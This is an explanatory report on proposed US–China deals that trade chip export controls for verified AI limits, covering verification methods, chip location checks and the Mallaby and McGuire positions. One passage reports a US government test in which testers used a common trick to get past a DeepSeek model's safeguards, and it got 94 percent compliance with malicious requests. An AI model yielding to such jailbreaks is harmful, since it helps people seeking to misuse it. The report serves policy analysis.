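# Proposed US–China bargains that trade concessions for verified limits on AI

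## What the two countries would trade, and why they judge cheating differently

In a US–China bargain on artificial intelligence (AI), the two countries would limit the development or use of advanced AI, verify each other's compliance, and trade concessions to make the limits and checks acceptable to both. No such bargain exists yet. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These agreements provide for exchanges of information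 and state principles. Several analysts want verified limits, but they disagree about which concessions the countries should trade for them.

A US rule on chip sales to China already shows how hard it is to design checks that satisfy both sides. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department set conditions for selling Chinese buyers the H200, an AI chip a step below the best from the American company Nvidia. The chips must first pass through the United States for testing, and the US government takes a share of the revenue. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from a research center in Shanghai, reports that these conditions heightened Chinese fears of tampering and of backdoors, hidden features that would let an outsider spy on a chip or disable it. Members of Congress want more checking, because a test before shipment cannot show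 where a chip ends up or what it computes. The Chip Security Act, a bill that a Chatham House expert discusses in WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorized locations. Such tracking would please legislators who worry about diversion, but it would be even more intrusive for buyers who already fear sabotage. The rule doesn't limit AI itself, but negotiators of an AI limit would face the same problem with more at stake.

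### Terms

Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the state that must show its compliance the Prover and the state that judges it the Verifier. In many agreements, each state plays both roles. As a historical example, the study cites the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

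Undetected cheating is a breach that the agreed checks miss, or find too late for the other state to respond. A state's tolerance is the highest chance of undetected cheating at which it still prefers the agreement to no agreement. A state with a tolerance of 5 percent would sign if its advisers estimated that chance at 3 percent and refuse if they estimated it at 10 percent. Intrusiveness is how much access to sites, staff, code or data a check requires. A meter on a data center's power line needs little access, while an inspector who reads the code of a training run needs a lot. More access usually makes cheating harder to hide, so the two states have to find checks that keep the chance of undetected cheating within both states' tolerances without requiring more access than either will grant.

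Trades can make that easier. A side payment is a benefit, other than a limit on AI, that one state gives the other for accepting an agreement or its checks. An example is a license to buy chips in return for admitting inspectors. Reciprocity means that each side accepts obligations or access that match the other's. If American inspectors visit a data center in Guizhou, Chinese inspectors visit one in Virginia. Phasing splits a deal into stages, and each stage goes ahead only if both sides kept to the one before. The two countries might exchange chip counts in the first year, then open buildings to inspection only if the counts prove accurate.

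A conditional concession lasts only while the recipient complies. For example, a chip license might lapse if its holder turns away an inspector. The trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan in October 2025 works somewhat like this. Heritage Foundation's *The Trump–Xi Summit* notes that the truce contained many reversible and time-bound commitments, and recommends treating the leaders' next meeting as a "compliance checkpoint". The Fudan analysts doubt that China will accept "conditional approval" of chip purchases in place of fair market access, because doing so could amount to recognizing American authority over supply chain rules.

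### What an agreement could limit, and what inspectors could check

The simplest limit is a cap on training scale, the number of calculations developers may use to train one model. Another is a cap on capability. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, give the example of tests that measure how far a model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. A developer whose model failed would have to fix the problem before releasing it widely. States could also ban some kinds of research, such as work on AI systems that design their own successors with little human involvement. A research ban is the hardest of these limits to police, because Baker and colleagues' methods cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and some experiments need far fewer chips. Any of these rules may also fail to achieve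 its purpose. For example, better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of calculations, so a training cap that is safe one year may be too loose the next.

Most verification proposals start with compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI models, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and control more easily than data or algorithms. Inspectors could count chips and search for undeclared data centers. Inside a declared data center, they could install devices that record the traffic between chips or the power they draw. They could also rerun part of a training job on machines that both sides trust and compare the result with what the owner declared. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage could reveal some of what these checks miss. Much of the equipment is unfinished. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify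 rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the hardware-based checks until research on them advances substantially. Interviews and whistleblower programs could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that punishes disclosure.

### Why the tolerances differ

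How much risk of undetected cheating a state will tolerate depends on how much it gains if both sides keep the deal and how much it loses if the other side secretly breaks it. The United States and China differ on both counts, partly because the United States is ahead. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who worked on AI policy toward China in the Biden White House, puts the American lead at eight months and regards it as a security asset. If the United States stopped at an agreed limit and China secretly did not, the lead could vanish in well under a year, leaving American inspectors little time to notice. For China, a deal is risky even if nobody cheats, because equal limits could lock in the American lead. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they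 blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. This is an American critic's summary of Chinese thinking, but American officials have given Chinese readers grounds for the suspicion. The Fudan analysts quote Bessent as saying that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead".

The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in models. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned about $53 billion over three years. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. At that ratio, if American firms hid 2 percent of their new computing power, the hidden part would match the entire annual output of China's chip industry. A counting error that American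 officials would call trivial could therefore look enormous to Chinese officials. American officials have a different problem, because no American sales record covers Chinese-made chips, which took 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to industry figures that Chan cites.

How much cheating a country can tolerate also depends on what it expects from AI. In Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do nearly any mental task a person can, and many American developers are racing to build it. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and government offices. A government that expects the first AGI to decide the contest between the two powers can tolerate almost no undetected cheating,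 while one that expects the benefits to come from years of adoption can worry less about a rival secretly gaining a few months. Chan's account implies that Beijing should be more relaxed about cheating than Washington, but Chinese opinion is not uniform. Lu Chuanying, writing in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), calls AGI a political and economic issue "of paramount strategic importance". A breach could also do great damage well before anyone reaches AGI. Chan says it would be bad for the United States if China were first to a model like Anthropic's Mythos and could try it on American cyber defenses.

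Both states also have secrets, so each wants lighter checks on itself. Leading American firms keep their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, secret and sell access to the models. Many Chinese firms publish theirs, so a check that exposed weights would harm the American firms more. Chinese institutions guard other things. Sun Chenghao, in the Tsinghua collection, considers nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term. More information also becomes public in the United States than in China. An analysis in Lawfare contrasts the United States, where courts, journalists, researchers and local communities all press their views on AI policy, with China, which has no independent center of pressure outside the state. Chinese analysts can learn a good deal about American data centers from lawsuits and local newspapers.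 Americans studying China's data centers have fewer such sources, and so have more reason to ask for formal inspections.

Each side's view of the other's record may be the hardest difference to resolve through bargaining. McGuire calls China's record of keeping arms control commitments poor, and points to the smuggling of American chips and to "distillation attacks", in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* adds that state-affiliated Chinese hackers remain inside critical American infrastructure. McGuire concludes that no one could verify a Chinese promise to limit AI. In their technical studies, Baker and Harack and their colleagues agree that important tools are missing today, but they think states could build them.

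Chinese writers object to American control over AI safety standards. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua, argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of American industrial policy. Dong also says that American institutions write most of the standards for products that American firms build, and that access to the most advanced models depends more on geopolitical camps than on safety records. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, cited in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, wants reciprocal exchange and rejects compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Recent American policy has reinforced the complaint. Semafor's *China warns US against AI sanctions* reports that Washington raised tariffs that Beijing said the US had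 promised to cap, threatened to penalize Chinese AI firms over distillation, and considered banning Chinese open models.

Americans mostly fear that China will break a limit in secret. The Chinese complaints are mostly that Washington will openly write the test to suit its own firms, or take back a benefit after China has made its concessions. More sensors in Chinese data centers would address the American fear but not the Chinese complaints. Those complaints are not objections to verification itself. Dong says that rivals should build checks before they trust each other, as the Cold War powers did with seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections. Dong wants the checks to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, and points to cryptographic methods that can prove what a model did without revealing its weights. These are scholars' views, though, and official statements are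 vaguer. The Chinese government's announcement of the AI dialogue in May 2026 gave no details of its scope.

### What each side holds that the other wants

Chip export controls are the American asset that analysts discuss most. These US rules restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chan traces the controls to two rounds of policy. The first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and kept the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, from reaching China. The Biden administration restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools more broadly in October 2022 and in 2023. The controls are not a full ban, because the Commerce Department can license sales. In a November 2026 story listed by the Council on Foreign Relations, Reuters reported that US officials had approved the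 sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, by a House committee's count. A US negotiator could therefore offer more licenses or better chips, or threaten to grant fewer licenses.

Chipmaking tools might be worth more to Beijing in the long run. Chan says China's main bottleneck in the near term is its capacity to make advanced chips. Without the best lithography machines, Chinese factories must make several passes with older ones, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of each. Washington cannot offer this concession alone, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. American firms also control access to their AI models, which Chinese software developers like to use. Chan singles out Anthropic's Claude and notes that Anthropic has been tightening access.

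Both countries have safety methods to trade. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) credits the United States with deeper research into dangerous capabilities and China with four years' experience of registering and testing models under mandatory rules. Some of this trade may already be starting. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Bessent's plan for a dialogue in which the two countries would share testing methods.

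China could limit the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately and which developers cannot recall. Bessent has said he wants to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, so this limit would serve a stated American goal. China would also be giving up an advantage. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and free access is a large part of their appeal. A deal that went beyond AI could also cover rare earths, metals that electronics and motors need and whose supply China dominates. Before the May 2026 summit, a paper from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP 2026) listed assurances on rare earth supply among Trump's likely aims and eased technology controls among Beijing's.

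Each country also has information about where its own data centers are, how many chips they contain and what those chips are doing. A country that shares this information both makes a concession and supplies part of the verification.

Some people on both sides dislike the idea of trading concessions for AI safety. An expert named Teng told China Daily that safety cooperation "is not a concession" and called it self-protection. American officials kept chip controls out of their September proposal for an AI incident alert system (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

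### Four positions

- Ease the controls for a pact: some would relax chip controls in return for a safety agreement, a case that draws on the argument of the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whom The Wire China interviewed, that the controls have failed and the two countries should negotiate.
- Apply pressure first: McGuire would tighten the controls, confine any talks to safety, and seek an agreement only after a wider American lead has changed Beijing's calculations.
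- Exchange safety work and leave chips out: Sheehan would have each country improve its own safeguards while sharing what it learns, and would treat binding agreements as a bonus.
- Open the data centers: others would let each country inspect the other's AI facilities, perhaps with the help of a jointly verified data center, which Harack and colleagues propose as a place to run checks without exposing either side's secrets.

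## The case for easing chip controls in return for a safety pact

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls before he proposed trading them. He defended them in a long Washington Post essay in January 2023, three months after the Biden administration imposed them. He thought they might keep China from building frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and give the United States a large lead. After a trip to China in 2026, he reversed his position in The New York Times and explained why in The Wire China's interview *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026).

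### Mallaby's argument

Mallaby first argues that the controls have achieved little. He told The Wire China in May 2026 that Chinese developers were only six months behind, though by June his estimate was eight months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12–14 months, and notes that it narrowed while Washington was tightening the controls. The gap might have narrowed faster without them, however. Mallaby grants that the controls slow China "a bit", and McGuire expects them to hurt more as models need more computing power.

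Mallaby distinguishes the danger of war between two superpowers armed with AI from the danger that criminals, terrorists or rogue states get hold of powerful models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, a podcast recorded in June 2026, he says that the Cold War powers contained the danger of war through mutual deterrence. They limited the spread of nuclear weapons through the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In his view, the chip controls deal only with the rivalry between the powers. Even if Chinese developers were 12 or 15 months behind, one of them would soon match Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, and would publish the weights if it followed current practice. Anyone could then remove the safeguards, and nobody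 could switch the model off. Anthropic and OpenAI cut off access for hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT in an attack in Mexico, but they could not have done so if the hackers had been running a model on their own machines.

This reasoning holds whether the gap is three months or fifteen, though a lead still has some benefit. Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, told Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* that American models can find and fix software flaws before an equally strong Chinese model becomes public. Mallaby answered that American companies do business everywhere, so the fixes would have to reach French banks as well as American ones. He added that no similar fix can protect people against a bioweapon.

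If open-weight models are the danger, an American ban on them accomplishes little while Chinese developers keep publishing theirs, so Washington needs Beijing's agreement. Mallaby thinks the chip controls are an obstacle to that agreement. He calls them "an act of aggression" that disrupted some of China's most important companies. Debating McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he argued that the United States had to choose in 2022 between treating China as the threat and recruiting it against other threats. He would now consider offering to remove or loosen the controls as a "sweetener." In June he described a smaller trade, in which Washington would give up "a little bit" of the restriction on chips.

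Mallaby would not drop the controls unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin while they remain in force. He is sure Washington should try for a deal, though he doesn't know whether it would get one.

The argument also assumes that Washington gives up little because extra chips would add little to Chinese capabilities, yet that Beijing wants the chips badly enough to make concessions for them. Both could be true, since China might want more chips to run AI in its factories and hospitals, and might resent the controls as an insult, even if looser rules barely changed the date of its first Mythos-level model. But the Chatham House expert in WiredGov notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built a competitive model through better memory management and synthetic data. If Chinese developers can increasingly do without American chips, Beijing should be willing to concede less to get them.

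Mallaby's evidence on Chinese attitudes is thin, as he says. He spent eight days in four cities on a book tour and had about 30 conversations about AI, mostly with researchers and technology companies. People brought up safety without prompting, which surprised him because friends from the Biden administration had told him that the Chinese did not think of technology as a source of catastrophe. His translator warned him that this was "an elite conversation" and that the Communist Party had little will to do anything but accelerate. The trip is good evidence that some people in China care about AI safety, but much weaker evidence of what the Party would sign.

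### The terms he has in mind

Under Mallaby's pact, each government would require a review of frontier models before release and control how developers release them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Testers would try to get a model to help with a bioweapon, a cyberattack or flooding a city from a dam, and a model that helped could not be sold. Neither country would allow open weights for models this dangerous. Mallaby expects other countries to follow, since none of them has the chips, data centers and models to manage without the US and China. They could have access to AI if they accepted the same rules, and a country with a responsible safety institute could have its own switch to turn a model off.

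The United States has moved some way toward government review of AI models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day period in which developers share their most advanced models with the government before release. CEPA, an American policy institute, says that export controls on Anthropic's models then turned this voluntary review into required oversight.

China's position on open weights is less clear. President Xi endorsed open models in a July 2026 speech but, as Schneider noticed, also asked for the technology to be safe and controllable. At about the same time, according to CNAS (2026), Beijing announced draft export controls that signaled a possible move away from open weights. Schneider thinks that if open models prove as dangerous as Mallaby fears, China will probably restrict them for its own reasons, and Washington may not need to give anything in return.

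When his interviewer at The Wire China raised a similar point, Mallaby had already answered that Beijing might lock down a dangerous model at home and still let open versions go abroad, where they would destabilize Western networks. China's draft export controls could address this worry because they would govern what leaves the country. If the final version stops developers from publishing their strongest models, China will have conceded, for nothing in return, part of what Mallaby would ease chip controls to get.

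### Whether tighter controls spoil the talks

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, argues that the controls harm diplomacy. In a May 2026 memo, Anthropic called for tighter controls and predicted that a larger American lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Triolo replied that the memo gives no reason why such engagement would survive the diplomatic damage. In a post quoted by the news site Domino Theory, he wrote that a strategy of publicly blaming Chinese progress on loopholes and illicit copying "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

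Triolo made the longer case in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review. It argues that no safety rules can work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and that American policy pushes both away. US blacklists, for example, make it harder for Chinese AI organizations to attend international conferences. The belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage also makes both governments unwilling to slow down. Triolo proposes a bilateral forum on AI, with confidence-building measures that could include easing controls on hardware for inference (running models that are already trained). This would be narrower than a general loosening of controls but still a meaningful concession, since reasoning models and AI agents need a great deal of inference.

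Triolo and Mallaby would ask China for nearly opposite things in return. Mallaby wants to end open weights for dangerous models, while Triolo wants the whole industry to move toward open weights because, he argues, secret models leave each government guessing how close the other is to AGI. A US negotiator could not use both arguments for the same pact.

Chinese officials have linked safety talks to chips at least once. When the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) that opposes any "chips for safety" deal. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that AI negotiations still revolved mostly around chip controls and limits on compute after Trump returned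 to office. Mallaby thinks Washington should not walk out of talks just because the Chinese side brings up the controls.

Chinese scholars and state media link chip controls to safety talks more loosely. Analysts at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, worry that American sanctions and export controls, together with Chinese countermeasures such as Alibaba's internal ban on Claude, could start a cycle that undermines the dialogue. According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for recommending tougher measures instead of advocating dialogue. An early concession might matter because, according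 to an article in China-US Focus, Chinese diplomats tend to see trust as a precondition for cooperation, while Western ones expect rules and transparency to build it.

This evidence supports Triolo's claim that the controls damage the talks. It is weaker support for Mallaby's trade, because a complaint about chip controls is not an offer to restrict open weights if the controls are lifted. Tsinghua CISS also argues that the two countries should keep talking about AI safety during wider strategic competition, which suggests that some Chinese experts would not make talks conditional on access to chips. Beijing agreed to a dialogue in May 2026 while Washington still withheld chips more advanced than the H200, so strict controls do not rule out talks. But Washington had approved limited H200 sales four months earlier, and Beijing might have been less willing to talk without them.

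### Chips with built-in checks

Conditional export controls tie the restrictions on a chip to its security features, so a manufacturer that makes its chips harder to smuggle or misuse can sell more of them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, develops a version in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

Burga would amend a US rule that lets a company in a partly restricted country import the equivalent of up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a license. Smugglers could claim the allowance repeatedly by setting up shell companies. Burga would therefore cut it to 200 ordinary chips in countries where diversion is a concern, including Malaysia and Singapore, and keep the 1,700 limit for chips with a new "High Security" certificate. The allowance is part of a set of chip rules from January 2025 that the Trump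 administration has chosen not to enforce, so the details would need updating.

A chip could qualify if its location can be verified. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than about 200 kilometers away. The test narrows the location to an area tens to hundreds of miles across and does not reveal what the chip is computing. An owner could take the chip offline, but the missing replies would alert the authorities. To fake the replies, someone would have to extract a secret key from each chip and precisely time thousands of forged answers. Burga thinks only a hostile, state-backed group might manage this.

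A chip could also qualify by being less useful for forbidden work. The manufacturer might slow the links between chips so that a large group of them would be poor at training a big model. Or the chip might need a license that the seller renews periodically, and run slowly once the license expires. Burga also suggests meters that record how much a chip is used without exposing the data. In every case, the manufacturer would have to show that tampering is costly or leaves traces. Some chips already have the functions needed for location checks, but secure versions of the other features may take years of research.

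Burga's paper rules out sales to China and Russia because a determined state might defeat any of the mechanisms. Since its plan only adds restrictions to less secure chips, controls would be no weaker than before even if the mechanisms failed. A deal with China would lack that protection, because the United States would be shipping chips it now withholds. If Chinese engineers defeated the mechanisms, China would have those chips with no working checks on them.

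The design is still attractive for a bargain because the chips offered as a concession could also help verify the pact. If Washington licensed a batch of chips for a declared data center in Guizhou, timed signals would show whether the chips had left the region, meters would show how heavily they were being used, and slow links could help enforce a cap on training. Renewable licenses would make the concession conditional, since Washington could stop renewing them after a breach, whereas with ordinary chips it could only refuse to sell more.

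The checks would cover only the chips that carried them, and Chinese-made chips already supply a large part of China's market. A developer could pass every check on its American chips while breaking the limit on Huawei's. A location test accurate to a hundred miles also could not distinguish a declared data center from a secret one across town. The licenses would let the United States shut off the chips, which is close to what Chinese buyers already fear. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes American policies for assuming that governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to US-controlled technology. Beijing might accept a lock if its own engineers could examine it and a joint body controlled renewals, but then Washington could no longer shut off the chips on its own.

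Renting out computing power is another way to keep a concession reversible. In the debate with Mallaby, McGuire pointed out that US law allows Chinese companies to train models on American cloud services, and that an American provider could cut off their access at any time. Halting chip exports would take a few years to have the same effect. Mallaby asked whether a provider could find the right accounts if Chinese developers rented through front companies. Under an agreement they would have to rent openly, which would make their access easier to cut off and make that possibility more obvious to Beijing.

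### Defining what the pact would ban

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and treaty expert, doubts the nuclear comparison at the center of Mallaby's case. After debating him, Mallaby told The Wire China that Goldsmith considers a nuclear weapon easy to recognize and fundamentally different from a civilian reactor. Goldsmith thinks AI's peaceful and harmful uses are much harder to separate, so a treaty would struggle to define the unacceptable ones. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further, arguing that because AI is a general-purpose technology, the analogy raises false hopes of controlling how models spread.

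Mallaby did not directly rebut the objection in the interview, but his June remarks address it. Governments would test each model before release, so a treaty would not need to list every forbidden use. He also argues that developers must train these models on huge clusters of chips, which governments can see and regulate, in response to people who say that software crosses borders invisibly.

This replaces a definition with a test, and the two governments would then have to agree on the questions and the pass mark. That may be easier for bioweapons than for hacking, where finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Dong's complaint about American control of safety standards would apply to every question. The point about clusters holds for the largest training runs, but McGuire warns that better algorithms could eventually fit dangerous abilities into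 a model small enough to run on a personal computer. A ban on open weights is easier to word, since a developer either publishes the weights or does not, but the test would still be needed to determine which models the ban covers.

Goldsmith's objection also bears on whether the trade would be fair. Negotiators could define the American concession exactly, by chip model, performance and number, but the Chinese obligation would rest on test results that experts could dispute.

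The nuclear precedent fits badly in another way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to build a bomb. Mallaby's terms for smaller countries follow that model, but he would offer chips to the other superpower, which would help enforce the rules. McGuire noted that China joined the treaty only in 1992.

### What the offer leaves unspecified

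Mallaby has described a general direction for negotiations but has not said how many chips the United States would sell, or which ones. His "sweetener" could mean abolishing the controls or approving a few more licenses. It might also include chipmaking tools, which would help China long after a shipment of chips was out of date. The number of chips sold also affects safety, because a larger stock would let a cheating developer advance faster and leave the United States less time to respond.

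How to verify compliance is just as unsettled. Under his plan each government reviews its own country's models, and neither would have an obvious way to tell whether the other's reviews were thorough or a formality. The ban on open weights would be easier to monitor, since anyone can see when a developer posts a model online, but a private transfer of the weights to a hacking group would leave no such public sign.

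The proposal also does not specify what would follow a breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argued in a July paper that Beijing intends to cheat on AI agreements. It claimed that American courts would hold American companies to the rules, while Communist Party members would ensure that China broke them. The claim about Chinese intentions is an assertion, but the legal systems do differ, and a pact that relied on each country to enforce the rules at home would favor the one with weaker courts.

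Under a fuller offer, the United States might supply a fixed number of chips each quarter on 90-day licenses, and stop renewing them if a Chinese developer published a model that had failed an agreed test. That would give Beijing a continuing reason to comply. Ending the renewals would not undo a breach, because nobody can recall published weights, and China could keep using any chips whose locks its engineers had already broken.

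## The case for pressure before any bargain

Chris McGuire agrees with Mallaby that the United States and China will eventually have to cooperate on AI safety, since a terrorist who built a biological weapon with an AI model could threaten both countries. But McGuire, who was once the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia, thinks Beijing will accept meaningful limits only when it is much further behind. He would therefore have Washington tighten the chip controls now and bargain later.

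### McGuire's argument

McGuire made his case shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. In his view, the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, and it believes it can close an eight-month gap. A binding limit on Chinese AI would make that harder, so he expects Beijing to either refuse one or sign it and cheat. He thinks Chinese officials will come to safety talks anyway, because they see the talks as a way to get American technology.

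McGuire thinks a wider gap would change Beijing's mind. He estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. If Chinese leaders saw the gap growing and regarded American models as a grave threat, they would accept limits of their own in exchange for even modest limits on those models. They would also be more likely to comply, because they would expect Washington to use its better models to catch them cheating and would fear its response.

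He calls this plan "maximum pressure". Washington would close the loopholes that let Chinese firms buy, rent or smuggle American chips, or make their own with American tools. Safety talks could go on, but chip controls would not be on the agenda. He considers two alternatives and rejects both:

- Loosen the controls and let China catch up. Washington would then have to hope that China kept its promises and did not turn its new capabilities against the United States.
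- Keep current policy and wait for a crisis. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when their countries came close to war. Nine months later they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. An AI disaster might persuade Chinese leaders in the same way, but McGuire does not want American security to depend on one.

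Mallaby would loosen the controls only in return for a pact, so his trade is not on this list. In their Council on Foreign Relations debate, McGuire said the Biden administration had not tried to recruit China as a partner in 2022 because officials doubted that it would cooperate in good faith. They also thought the United States could keep a lasting lead, which they considered much safer than managing AI jointly. McGuire added that rivals can still cooperate on a shared danger. During the Cold War, the United States quietly worked with Moscow on permissive action links, coded locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from arming a nuclear weapon.

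McGuire bases much of his pessimism on what he considers China's poor arms control record. But he names no broken commitment, and Beijing's long refusal to accept substantive arms control with the United States is not a treaty violation. Chinese policy has also changed over time. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a University of Maryland working paper, traces continuity and change in Beijing's positions on nonproliferation, confidence-building measures and the nuclear test ban.

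One of McGuire's predictions already looks too strong. In 2024 the two countries agreed that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire called this "a class of one" and expected no similar restraint on any other military use of AI. In November 2026 AsiaOne reported a broader agreement, on human involvement in military decisions generally. But it is only a principle, and an officer who approved every target an AI system picked might satisfy it.

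### How much tighter controls could add

McGuire's figure that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026 covers Chinese factories' output, but Chinese developers have access to more than that. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress estimate that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much computing power as China, which fits McGuire's figure. They estimate that American companies have access to only about ten times as much as Chinese companies, which narrow the gap by buying licensed chips, smuggling banned ones and renting others through cloud services. Foreign factories may also be making chips for Chinese front companies. The White House says that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on top Nvidia chips it rented in Thailand.

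So the controls could be made much tighter. McGuire predicted in the debate that they will hurt more each year, because Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's and, on Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times worse in two years. He said that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough chips to train a frontier model in a reasonable time unless it got them from abroad. He compared the chips at greater length in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

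It is less clear that tighter controls would produce a lead of 18 or 24 months. Fist and colleagues think the lead could exceed two years, but only if the United States combines several policies. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools would add "several months" and, by an industry estimate, stopping distillation would add about seven more. The United States would also have to build data centers faster and protect its models from theft. By these estimates, export controls alone would leave the lead closer to one year than to two. McGuire gives no calculation for his higher estimate.

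Washington began to close one loophole in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, and for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must also identify their users. But this is far from maximum pressure, since the same administration had approved large chip sales to China in the preceding months.

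### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic wants similar policies. *2028* (2026), its May paper that Triolo criticized, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens chip controls, stops distillation and promotes American AI abroad. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and democracies have time to set the rules. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, China's government uses them for repression and hacking, and Chinese companies win customers with low prices.

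Anthropic argues that a close race harms safety in both countries because developers release models sooner and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The company expects a large American lead to help safety talks by giving the United States more influence over Chinese practice.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. Chinese developers compete with it for customers, often with free models. Distillation lets them copy some of what Anthropic spent heavily to develop, and a campaign to sell American AI abroad would help Anthropic sell Claude. This is a reason to look for support from people who would not profit from the policies, though it does not make Anthropic's argument wrong.

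It cites evidence that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures show that Chinese safeguards were weaker, but not that a longer American lead would strengthen them. Chinese developers who had fallen two years behind might cut more corners to catch up. American developers also race each other, and a longer lead over China would not stop that.

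### Keeping the controls to trade later

Supporters of the controls also argue that the restrictions give Washington negotiating leverage. Countries wait for an arms control treaty before giving up weapons. If Washington let China have as many chips as it wanted before talks began, China could race on nearly equal terms and would have less reason to accept a pause. Ending the controls now would also undo little of the diplomatic damage, since Beijing would remember the years of restrictions. The commentator Mark Beall wrote in Townhall (2026) that the 2024 talks produced nothing because Washington had no leverage then, and that it has some now.

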